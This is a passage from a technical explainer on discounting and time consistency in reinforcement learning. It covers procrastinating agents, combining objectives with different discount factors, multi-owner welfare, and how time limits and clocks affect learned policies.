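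A person who wants to be resolute often needs an outside constraint, such as a deposit they lose if they skip the gym. A designer can make a software agent resolute by measuring its delays from the start of the episode, which ties the weights to dates instead of delays and so satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The agent then needs a clock. Skalse and Abate show that in some tasks no resolute policy can rely on the current state alone, because the right action in a state depends on when the agent arrives there. In tasks that are certain to end, naive and sophisticated agents never need a clock.

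### Procrastination in a simulated agent

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions on AIμ, an agent derived from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a general reinforcement learner. AIμ knows exactly how its environment works, so any change of plan must come from the discounting or from planning errors. At each step, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or advance along a six-step route that ended in a reward of 1,000. Each run lasted 200 steps. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

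With exponential discounting, the agent never acted inconsistently. It took the small reward throughout when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792, and followed the long route when $\gamma$ was 0.6 or more, for a total of 33,000. With hyperbolic discounting, it was consistent at ten of the eleven settings of the impatience parameter. At the remaining setting, 1.8, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then set out for the 1,000, but it never set out and acted inconsistently 200 times.

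The agent is procrastinating, but its behaviour doesn't match the paper's formula. With the parameter at 1.8, setting out at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while taking the small reward of 4 first and then setting out is worth about 89, so the agent should have left immediately. The agent also became more far-sighted as the parameter rose, although the formula implies the reverse. The software may have used the parameter differently. In theory, slightly different rewards would produce this behaviour. If the small reward were 20, taking it first would be worth about 105, and a naive agent would put off the trip forever.

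The run with power discounting has a similar problem. Lamont and colleagues report no inconsistent actions. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the long route, as an agent with a growing horizon might. But with their exponent of 1.01, the reward of 1,000 should already have been worth about 164 at the first step, far more than a few rewards of 4. The agent may therefore have taken the small reward at first because its planner was approximate. The experiment illustrates the theory, but it is weak evidence about which settings make an agent abandon its plans.

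### Building a hyperbolic curve from exponentials

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward for standard learning algorithms, which rely on multiplying the value of the next state by the same factor every time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* gave a way round this in 2019, based on the identity

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{t}\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

Averaging the exponential curves for all discount factors between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbolic curve with $k = 1$, and weighting the factors differently gives the curves for other values of $k$. An agent can therefore approximate a hyperbolic curve by learning separate value estimates for several discount factors and taking a weighted sum. A sum of exponentials with different discount factors is not exponential, which is why adding up objectives with different discount factors can make an agent inconsistent.

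The identity can be interpreted in terms of risk (Sozou, 1998). If the chance of surviving each step is constant but unknown, and the agent considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, its probability of surviving $t$ steps is $1/(1+t)$.

Uncertainty about risk justifies hyperbolic weights dated from the start. It does not make preference reversals rational, though it is sometimes taken to. An agent that is still running at step 5 has evidence that the risk is low. Its chance of surviving one more step is now 6/7, so it values the 15 at about 12.9 and waits for it, as it planned. An agent that restarts the curve at every step ignores this evidence and still puts the chance at 1/2. Schultheis and colleagues build the update into their theory by dividing the probability of surviving until a later time by the probability of surviving until now.

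The 2019 paper's first test of the method was a task called Pathworld, in which the agent chooses once among several paths. Longer paths give larger rewards, but the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at each step. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, while estimates based on a single discount factor had errors of 0.566 or more. The advantage shrank when the risk was drawn from a uniform distribution instead of the one the method assumed, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266 for the best single factor. Because the agent chooses only once, it had no opportunity to abandon a plan.

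On Atari video games, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong baseline called Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned the same set of value estimates and acted on an exponentially discounted one did about equally well. The gain came from learning about many horizons at once rather than from choosing actions hyperbolically. Learning about many horizons seems to help a network represent the game.

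### Keeping the weights consistent as time passes

The 2019 agent combines its estimates with the same weights at every step, which restarts the hyperbolic curve each time. Moghimi and colleagues (2026) correct this by updating the weights. If $w_i$ is the initial weight of discount factor $\gamma_i$, its weight after $t$ steps is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i \gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j \gamma_j^t}.$$

Suppose an agent starts with equal weights on the discount factors 0.9 and 0.99. After 50 steps, the weight on 0.9 has fallen below 1%, so the agent is almost as patient as one that uses 0.99 alone. A survivor should update in the same way about an unknown risk. Moghimi and colleagues describe the result as optimal under pre-commitment, which makes their agent resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense.

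They trained this agent on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with ten discount factors and three random seeds per game, and compared it with several alternatives.

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 method | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| The 2019 method with a clock added | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors learned, acting on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
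| A single factor, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The comparison with the clock is the most informative, because the consistent agent has to know the time and the original 2019 method doesn't. Once both had a clock, the mean improvement fell from 39.9% to 15.7%, so much of the original advantage may have come from knowing the time. Moghimi and colleagues plausibly attribute the rest to consistency, but the updated weights also make the agent more patient as a game goes on, and patience itself may help in Atari. The agent that acted on the largest factor counts against this explanation, because it was patient from the start and still did worse. However, it had no clock, so a patient exponential agent with a clock would be a better test.

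*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lets the agent learn the weights. The agent keeps value estimates for ten discount factors. Nine have effective horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps, and the tenth doesn't discount. A small network chooses how much weight each estimate gets in each state. That network's training signal is undiscounted, so the discount factors are there to help the agent earn the largest total reward and do not represent a preference for early rewards.

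The agent had to learn three grid tasks in succession, with 4,000 episodes on each. The first was to collect 40 scattered items, and in earlier tests fixed horizons of 16 and 32 steps had worked best for it. The second was to reach a distant goal while avoiding lava, and horizons from 32 to 512 steps had worked well. The third offered eight small rewards worth 4 points in total and a 36-point jackpot that disappeared after a time limit, and the best horizon was 128 steps.

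Over ten seeds, the agent earned between 36 and 40 of the 40 points available in each task, about as much as agents with the best fixed discount factors. It always learned to collect the jackpot but was less reliable with the small rewards. In the third task, the network put most weight on good discount factors in only four seeds and on poor ones in five others. Samiei and colleagues reset the exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed and chose each task's learning rate by hand, so the agent did not adapt entirely by itself. They did not compare their method with others that adjust the discount factor during training.

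This design does not guarantee time consistency, because the network can change the relative weights of future steps from one state to the next. But the danger is smaller than for a naive agent, because each value estimate assumes that the agent will keep following its actual policy, including any later changes in the weights. The agent therefore accounts for its own future behaviour, much as a sophisticated agent does.

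### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. One use is to learn what a person wants so that a machine can help them get it. Most methods assume that the person discounts exponentially, which is a poor assumption if people discount hyperbolically.

If someone presses two buttons equally often, both may give an immediate reward of 10. Or one may give 10 immediately and the other 20 a step later, with the person halving the value of anything one step away. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and watching more presses won't show which is right. The difference matters for a machine that acts for this person with $\gamma = 0.9$, because under the second explanation it would value the delayed 20 at 18 and always press that button.

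Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They model a person who chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best, and who may be naive, resolute or sophisticated. In nearly every environment whose episodes are certain to end, for any reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor $\gamma$. The only exception is when $\gamma$ equals the weight the person gives to a one-step delay, which is 0.5 for the curve $1/(1+t)$. Even then, the person's behaviour does not determine the optimal policy in some environments, because the two discount curves differ at longer delays.

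The result holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the person's discount function, so it would remain a problem even if the method Schultheis and colleagues propose for estimating that function from a person's decisions worked perfectly. But the proof concerns behaviour in a single environment, and observing behaviour in a second one can help. If both buttons paid out five steps later than before, a person with hyperbolic weights would still be indifferent between two payments of 10. But if the payments were 10 after five steps and 20 after six, the person would value them at 1.67 and 2.86 and would press the second button more often.

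An observer who learned the exact rewards would still have to decide which of the person's preferences to serve. In the gym example, a machine that served the preferences the person had when buying the membership would get them to exercise, while one that served their preferences a step later would let them go home.

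## Can one reward function serve both short-term and long-term objectives?

A designer may want an agent to be patient about some things and impatient about others. The courier robot, for instance, might have to deliver today's parcels and also limit wear on its wheels, which need to last for years. The obvious method is to give each objective its own reward and discount factor and add up the results, but this can fail, as Pitis (2023) shows with a small example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

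Every day an agent chooses between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the benefits of work come later. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted returns from work and play.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
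|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, play is worth 0.5 today and 0.25 tomorrow, while work is worth 0.3 today and 0.27 tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent will again value that day's play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, so it will play and put off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

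Even a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, would compare 0.5 with 0.3 and play, unless its later choices depended on what it did today.

Adding two objectives with constant daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 produces an objective whose discount factor changes over time. If a reward counts equally towards both, its average weight after $k$ days is $(0.5^k + 0.9^k)/2$, which gives 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.43 and 0.36 for $k = 0$ to $4$. The ratio of each weight to the previous one rises from 0.70 to 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84, and approaches 0.90. The resulting curve resembles hyperbolic discounting.

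With a single reward for each action and a single discount factor, no choice of numbers can make "play once, then work" the only best plan. The agent faces the same situation every day, so any choice favours play every day, favours work every day, or makes all plans equally good.

### The impossibility theorem

Pitis proves a general version of this result. It concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, and it asks four things of an agent that combines several objectives:

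- The agent ranks uncertain futures coherently, so that one can represent its ranking by an expected value. (These are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.)
- The agent is time consistent.
- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the agent is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.
- The method works for any set of objectives, and each objective can make a difference to the result.

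The individual objectives must also meet the first two conditions. If there are at least three policies, none of them a random mixture of the other two, no combined preference can meet all four conditions.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two plans that start with the same action and differ afterwards. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the difference in value between them, as the two objectives see it one step later. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the individual values, with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. If we discount each objective first and then add, the difference between the plans is

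$$w_1\gamma_1 D_1 + w_2\gamma_2 D_2.$$

If we add first and then apply the combined agent's own discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$, it is

$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).$$

The two must be equal for every pair of plans. Mixing plans at random in the right proportions gives a pair for which $D_1$ is zero and $D_2$ isn't, so $\gamma_\Sigma$ must equal $\gamma_2$. For another pair, $D_2$ is zero and $D_1$ isn't, so $\gamma_\Sigma$ must also equal $\gamma_1$. Both can hold only if the objectives have the same discount factor. In the example, the combined agent would need a factor of 0.9 when only work is at stake and 0.5 when only play is.

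Discount factors that vary with the state don't avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem already allows them to depend on both state and action. Pitis also extends the argument, on practical rather than principled grounds, to agents that choose randomly but favour better options, as language models do.

At least one assumption therefore has to be dropped. One could let a single objective decide everything, or require all objectives to share one discount factor. Pitis leaves open whether there is an "objective" time preference that would justify a shared discount factor. Dropping time consistency would allow the procrastinator's behavior again. The coherence axioms also have critics, particularly the axiom that a ranking of two gambles shouldn't depend on outcomes they have in common. Pitis keeps all four conditions and instead drops a further assumption, that preferences depend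 only on the current state and not on what happened before.

Economists have had a similar debate about groups of people. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed that if the members of a group differ at all in patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is time inconsistent unless one member dictates. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that this result depends on a hidden assumption that the group must rank future plans in the same way at every date, which they call time invariance. Without this assumption, a group can be time consistent and still take everyone's preferences into account.

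The distinction also affects how to interpret the experiments. Jackson and Yariv reported that in their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people choosing on behalf of a group were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that the published version of the experiments had people make one-off choices between fixed plans. Such choices can reveal a failure of stationarity but not of time consistency, because nobody had to return to an earlier plan.

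### Letting the weights change

Pitis's repair is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor at every step:

$$w_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, w_i(t).$$

In the example, both weights start at 1. After one day they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so the agent values another day of play at 0.25 and a day of work at 0.27. It goes to work as planned, and its preference for work grows stronger each day after that. Millner and Heal had derived the same rule for groups, and Moghimi and colleagues use it to keep a mixture of discount factors consistent.

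To turn this into a reward function, the designer adds one number per objective to the agent's state. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by $\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$. If we set $\gamma_\Sigma$ to 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play falls to 5/9 of its previous value each day.

| Day | Reward for play | Reward for work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
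| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

An ordinary learning algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9 can now find the plan worth 3.20. So one reward function can serve both objectives if the state includes these numbers. This is much more efficient than storing the agent's whole history, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so the state could include a step count instead. The numbers depend on the agent's route if the factors vary with the state or action.

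The theorem doesn't determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. One could use the highest individual factor, or rescale the weights so they always add up to 1. The choice doesn't change which plan is best from the agent's current situation, but it does affect how values compare between situations. Pitis treats the choice as an open normative question and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

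As in Moghimi and colleagues' agent, the objective that discounts future rewards least gradually dominates. After eight days, a day of play would need a reward of about 33 to match a day of work with a reward of 0.3.

### How long should the first day's preferences bind?

Pitis argues against full consistency over long periods. A consistent agent acts at every later step on the preferences it had at the first. That seems fine for a procrastinator, but worse if people's preferences change or the agent outlives the people who set it up.

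Millner and Heal describe a case that favours consistency. A planner splits an inheritance equally between Ada and Bertha, who are 60-year-old twins. Ada spends her share quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would see that Bertha has more money left and give some of it to Ada, while a consistent planner would leave Bertha's savings alone. Millner and Heal think most people would find the transfer unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her half.

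Their other case is a country that finds a huge oil deposit. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much to extract, weighing their different opinions about what they owe later generations. Because each new group discusses this again, time invariance is a more plausible description of what will happen, though Millner and Heal don't claim it is right. An agent that serves the same few people throughout is closer to the twins case, while one that will serve their grandchildren is closer to the oil case.

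One could treat each moment as a separate generation and give all of them a say. Economists have found this harder than it sounds. Equal treatment conflicts with efficiency, which requires that making one generation better off and none worse off always counts as an improvement. Consider two endless sequences of generations, where 1 means a good life and 0 a bad one:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …
- 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

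The second is better for the first generation and the same for everyone else, so efficiency ranks it higher. But both contain infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so each is a rearrangement of the other. If equal treatment means that it doesn't matter who lives when, they must be equally good. (A weaker form of equal treatment, which lets only finitely many generations swap places, escapes this argument.)

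The procrastinator faces a version of the same conflict. Under a time-neutral criterion, which averages the value of the agent's prospects over all the days it lives through, working every day is best, with a value of 3.00. Playing only on the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 without lowering any later day's value, but a single day doesn't affect a long-run average.

In *What Is Sustainable Development*, Chichilnisky (1997) proposes two axioms that together are weaker than equal treatment: neither the present nor the future may dictate how sequences are ranked. The present dictates if, whenever one sequence ranks above another, there is a date after which no changes could reverse the ranking. The future dictates if changes to any finite number of generations never affect the ranking.

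A discounted sum violates the first axiom. Suppose it ranks one sequence above another by some margin. Chichilnisky puts each generation's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, so all the generations after a late enough date add less to the sum than that margin, and changing their welfare can't reverse the ranking. This is true for any discount factor below 1. A long-run average violates the second axiom because it ignores any finite number of generations. The sum of the two satisfies both axioms.

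To illustrate, take a discount factor of 0.5 per generation and scale the weights to add up to 1.

| Sequence | Discounted sum | Long-run average | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for ten generations, then 0.5 forever | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 forever | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0 for a thousand generations, then 0.91 forever | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The discounted sum is highest for the first sequence, which halves everyone's welfare from the eleventh generation on. The average is highest for the last, which sacrifices a thousand generations for a gain of 0.01. Only the combination is highest for the steady sequence. Chichilnisky also proves that, under some regularity conditions, every criterion that satisfies both axioms has this form, a weighted sum over generations plus a term that depends only on the very long run.

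Adding a long-run term to a discounted sum creates problems of its own. In Chichilnisky's model of a renewable resource such as a forest, a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. At a constant rate, the planner can always gain by exploiting the forest a little longer before letting it recover, because the delay doesn't change the long-run term. An agent that never collects a growing payout has a similar problem. The long-run term also behaves like an objective with a discount factor of 1, so a planner who adds it to a discounted sum, with the same weights in every generation, combines objectives that differ in patience, as the procrastinator does.

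Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the influence of past preferences fades. At each step the agent updates the number for each objective as follows:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\, \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\, w_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight the objective would have if the agent started afresh at the current moment. At $\eta = 1$ the agent is fully consistent, and at $\eta = 0$ it starts afresh every day. In the original example, with $\gamma_\Sigma$ at 0.9, any $\eta$ above 0.9 makes the agent play once and then work forever. Under a simpler alternative, which resets the numbers every $N$ steps, the agent would play again after each reset.

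Pitis tests the idea on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, the agent gradually shifts from an impatient love of play to valuing occasional play. Under the new preference, a day of play gives a reward of 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played recently, and the discount factor is 0.9, as for work.

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
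| 0 or 0.3 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

The last column measures value only by the agent's first-day preferences. By its later preferences, on a day when play is due, playing every ten days is worth 3.31 and working forever is worth 3.00. Setting $\eta$ to 0.9 therefore lowers the value by about 3% under the first-day preferences and raises it by about 10% under the preferences on those later days. The first-day loss is small because discounting gives little weight to what happens after two weeks.

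Pitis claims that historical discounting is efficient and treats distant moments alike, but supports this with the example, not a theorem. The agent is no longer fully consistent, though it departs from its plans slowly. A designer may want some departure. For example, Meinert and colleagues list desirable properties for agents that never stop learning, including the ability to revise how they trade delays against competing objectives as priorities change.

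### Two owners of one hotel

Different discount factors cause problems even when everyone receives the same rewards. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of 1 million each, and from the following year it would earn each of them 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. An agent runs the hotel and maximises the sum of their discounted returns.

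| Expand after | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would like to expand at once and Bob would like never to expand, but the total is highest if they wait exactly two years. Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67 from the first year of waiting, and she loses 0.44 and he gains 0.56 from the second. Her losses shrink by a third each year while his gains shrink by two thirds, so by the third year her loss of 0.30 is larger than his gain of 0.19.

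To carry out this plan, the agent needs to track the year, since the hotel is in the same condition in year three as in year one. An agent that recalculated every year with equal weights would always plan to expand in two years and never do it, for a total of 13.50. Pitis's changing weights would prevent this.

The two-year answer also depends on how we weigh Alice's returns against Bob's. A steady income of 1 a year is worth 3 to her and 1.5 to him because she is more patient, so adding their returns gives her more influence. If we rescale the returns so that a steady income is worth the same to both, the best plan is to wait three years. The method of Bahmani and colleagues can handle any weights on the two returns, but someone has to choose them.

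Without memory, the agent can only expand at once, never expand, or expand with a fixed probability each year. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year yields an expected total of 13.67, which beats both fixed choices. (The paper gives this figure for staying with probability 1/4, which would yield 13.25.) The best probability is about 19%, which yields 13.68, about 3% less than an agent with a counter achieves.

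Accepting that loss for the sake of simplicity still leaves a hard computational problem. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether a memoryless strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, even for two people with identical rewards. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in general, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, in which one tries to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, into a decision problem for the agent. In the decision problem, the agent can reach the same state by a short path or a long one, and the best action there depends on which path it took. A memoryless agent must choose one action per state, just as a solver must choose one truth value per variable, and it reaches the target only if the puzzle has a solution.

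The problem becomes easier when the agent has a counter. Bahmani and colleagues start by finding the best strategy for the most patient person, using the others' preferences only to break ties. After enough steps, departing from this strategy can't produce a net gain, because the gains to less patient people shrink faster than the losses to more patient ones. The agent therefore has to consider departures only during an initial period, and it can find the best ones by working backwards from the end of that period.

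In the hotel example, the most patient person's strategy is to expand at once, and the alternative is to wait. Bob's gain from waiting is initially 2.5 times Alice's loss, and this ratio halves every year. It falls below 1 after two years, so we need to consider waiting only in the first two. The resulting strategy is deterministic and depends only on the state and the number of steps so far.

The calculation takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger, provided that no two discount factors are too close together. If two are very close, the less patient person's gains fade only slightly faster, and the initial period can become extremely long. In an example constructed by Bahmani and colleagues, the factors are 100/199 and 101/201, which differ by about 0.000025, and the agent has to look 120,324 steps ahead.

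The agent has to look that far ahead because it must find the exact optimum. With discount factors near 0.5, everything after the first 100 steps has a weight of less than $10^{-29}$, so an agent that accepted a nearly optimal total could stop looking long before that.

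## When must an agent's preferences or policy depend on the clock?

The agent that runs Alice and Bob's hotel has to count the years because its owners differ in patience. An agent with one owner and no discounting can also need a clock if its time is limited.

An agent's best policy can depend on the clock even when its preferences don't. In the earlier courier robot example, docking at the charger on the starting tile is worth 0.2, reaching the door is worth 1, and either one ends the episode. This time, all rewards count equally, however late they come, but the robot has only a fixed number of moves. The door is always worth five times as much as the charger, yet from the starting tile the robot should head for the door only if it has at least four moves left. Otherwise, it should dock.

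An agent's preferences can depend on the clock even if its policy doesn't need to. In the shelf-and-door task, the robot should be at the shelf at step 2 and at the door at step 4, so its preferred tile changes with time. But the rule "go right until you meet the wall, then go down" earns the full return without using the time. If the two steps were 3 and 5, the robot would have to waste exactly one move on the way to the shelf. No fixed assignment of moves to tiles can do that, because a robot that bumped into a wall once would keep bumping into it forever.

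### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction finds the best policy for a fixed number of steps by starting with the last one. Write $V_k(s)$ for the most the robot can still collect from tile $s$ with $k$ moves left. With no moves left it can collect nothing, so $V_0(s) = 0$ everywhere. For larger $k$,

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + V_{k-1}(s') \,\right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $s'$ is the tile it leads to. If the action ends the episode, the second term is zero. For the charger and the door, this gives the following values and moves (where several moves tie, the table lists the most direct one).

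| Moves left | Starting tile, 4 from the door | 3 from the door | 2 from the door | 1 from the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, dock | 0 | 0 | 1, go on |
| 2 | 0.2, dock | 0.2, turn back | 1, go on | 1, go on |
| 3 | 0.2, dock | 1, go on | 1, go on | 1, go on |
| 4 | 1, set out | 1, go on | 1, go on | 1, go on |

A robot is three moves from the door and has two moves left. If it goes on, it can't collect any reward with its last move, so it turns back to the charger. With three moves left, it would go on to the door.

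Computing each row requires only the row above it, so the method takes little computation. With nine tiles and four actions, an episode of 20 moves takes 720 small calculations, even though the robot has about 1.1 trillion possible plans. If an action's outcome is uncertain, $V_{k-1}(s')$ becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

The best move from a tile depends on the clock here only because the episode has a fixed end. With no time limit and a constant discount factor, the agent needs only one best move for each tile, because the possible futures from that tile are the same on the first step as on the thousandth.

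A deadline can also change how much risk an agent should take. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) uses a task in which a car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. If the car stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of advancing one slot. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of advancing but a 10% chance of crashing. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

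Suppose the car is one slot away, and a failed attempt that doesn't end in a crash leaves it where it was. With one step left, it should overtake, since 0.8 is better than 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first, since that gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The driver's values are the same in both cases. Agents that Pardo and colleagues trained with the remaining time as an input learned to adapt their moves to it. Agents trained without it learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and the mixture varied from one training run to the next.

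### Goals that mention a time

Some goals refer to the clock themselves. A designer can write them as rewards that depend on the tile $s$ and the step $t$:

| Goal | Reward $r_t(s)$ |
|---|---|
| Be at the door at step 4 | 1 if $s$ is the door and $t = 4$, otherwise 0 |
| Reach the door by step 4 | 1 if $s$ is the door and $t \le 4$, otherwise 0; arrival ends the episode |
| Stay in the top row until step 6 | −1 if $s$ is outside the top row and $t < 6$, otherwise 0 |

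With a later deadline, rewarding every step at the door would again give the robot a reason to arrive as early as possible, so the deadline goal ends the episode on arrival.

People more often tell a robot to stay somewhere "until I tell you otherwise" than "until step 6". If nobody knows in advance when the release will come, the robot needs to know whether someone has released it, not what step it is. A single yes-or-no entry in its state can record this.

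None of the three rewards in the table is a Markov reward if the state is only the tile, since the same move to the same tile can earn different amounts at different steps. If the designer makes the state a pair $(s, t)$, the reward again depends only on the current state and action, and ordinary learning algorithms apply. Pardo and colleagues picture the result as a stack of copies of the environment, one for each step, with every action leading to the next copy. (Active inference designers can similarly give an agent a separate preference for each step.)

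The number of pairs of tile and step grows with the length of the episode. With nine tiles, a four-move episode has 45 pairs and a 1,000-move episode has 9,009. The yes-or-no entry for the release only doubles the nine tiles to 18 states. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each pair also learns slowly, because it doesn't apply what it learns about a tile at step 3 to the same tile at step 4.

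The kind of clock an agent uses affects how much of its policy it can reuse when a deadline changes. Suppose a robot has learned to meet a ten-step deadline, and its owner extends the deadline to twelve. If its clock counts the steps since the start, its old policy is now wrong, because at step 3 it has nine steps left instead of seven. If the clock counts the steps remaining, its old policy still holds, and it only has to learn what to do with eleven or twelve steps left. A goal tied to a particular step, such as being at the shelf at step 2, needs its own countdown to that step.

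A neural network can generalise between neighbouring times, though this depends on how the designer encodes them. Pardo and colleagues gave their networks the remaining time as one number between −1 and 1. A value of 0 means 500 steps remain in a 1,000-step episode but only 25 in a 50-step one, so a network trained with one limit would probably generalise poorly to the other.

### Is the time limit part of the task?

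Engineers often stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a race against the clock, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent then needs the remaining time as an input. In other cases the task has no end, and engineers cut episodes short only to restart the agent in varied situations. The learner should then count the rewards it could have earned after the cut.

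Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they estimate the value of a state partly from their own estimate for the next state. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, such an algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task has ended} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the cut is only a training convenience, the algorithm should use the second line there. If it uses the first, the agent will learn as if nothing follows the cut.

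The need for a clock is clearest in Pardo and colleagues' Last Moment problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives it a reward of −1 at every later step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at once yields a total of −8, and jumping on the last step yields 1. An agent without a clock can't tell which step it is on, so its best policy is never to jump.

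Leaving out the clock can harm learning even when the best policy doesn't need one. In another task, an agent on a grid can earn 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one, and each move costs 1. Episodes last three steps and start from a random cell. The best policy is to go to the nearest goal if it is within reach and otherwise to stay put. Q-learning without a clock learned to head for the nearest goal even when it was too far away, because bootstrapping spread high values outwards from the goals. By the formula Pardo and colleagues give, a cell four moves from the larger goal gets a value of about 12, although no episode that starts there can reach that goal. With the remaining time as an input, the agent learned the best policy. When the learner instead bootstrapped at the three-step cutoff, as if the limit were not part of the task, it learned to go to the larger goal from everywhere,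 which is right if time is unlimited.

Pardo and colleagues also tested PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, nearly all with a limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the remaining time to the agents' input improved performance and stability on many of them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, agents without this input often learned as quickly at first but then levelled off. At $\gamma = 1$, they often failed badly, because value estimates then differ most between early and late steps.

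One of the robots, Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward. When the time limit was part of the task and the robot had a clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance and then falling. When the learner bootstrapped at the time limit instead, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, after training on episodes of only 200 steps (the paper's detailed description gives 300). Nothing in the recorded data distinguishes these two tasks, so the designer has to decide whether the task continues after the last step.

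Wrongly treating a time-limit cutoff as an ending also interferes with experience replay, in which a learner stores past steps and trains on them again. As an agent improves, how often it reaches the time limit changes, so its old records become misleading. On a grid task with a 200-step limit, performance fell quickly as the store grew. With bootstrapping at the cutoff, the size of the store made almost no difference.

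Agents that can't observe the time still often do reasonably well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as time limits that are too long to matter, discounting that masks the effect of not knowing the time, and observations that reveal the time indirectly (a runner's distance from the start, for example).

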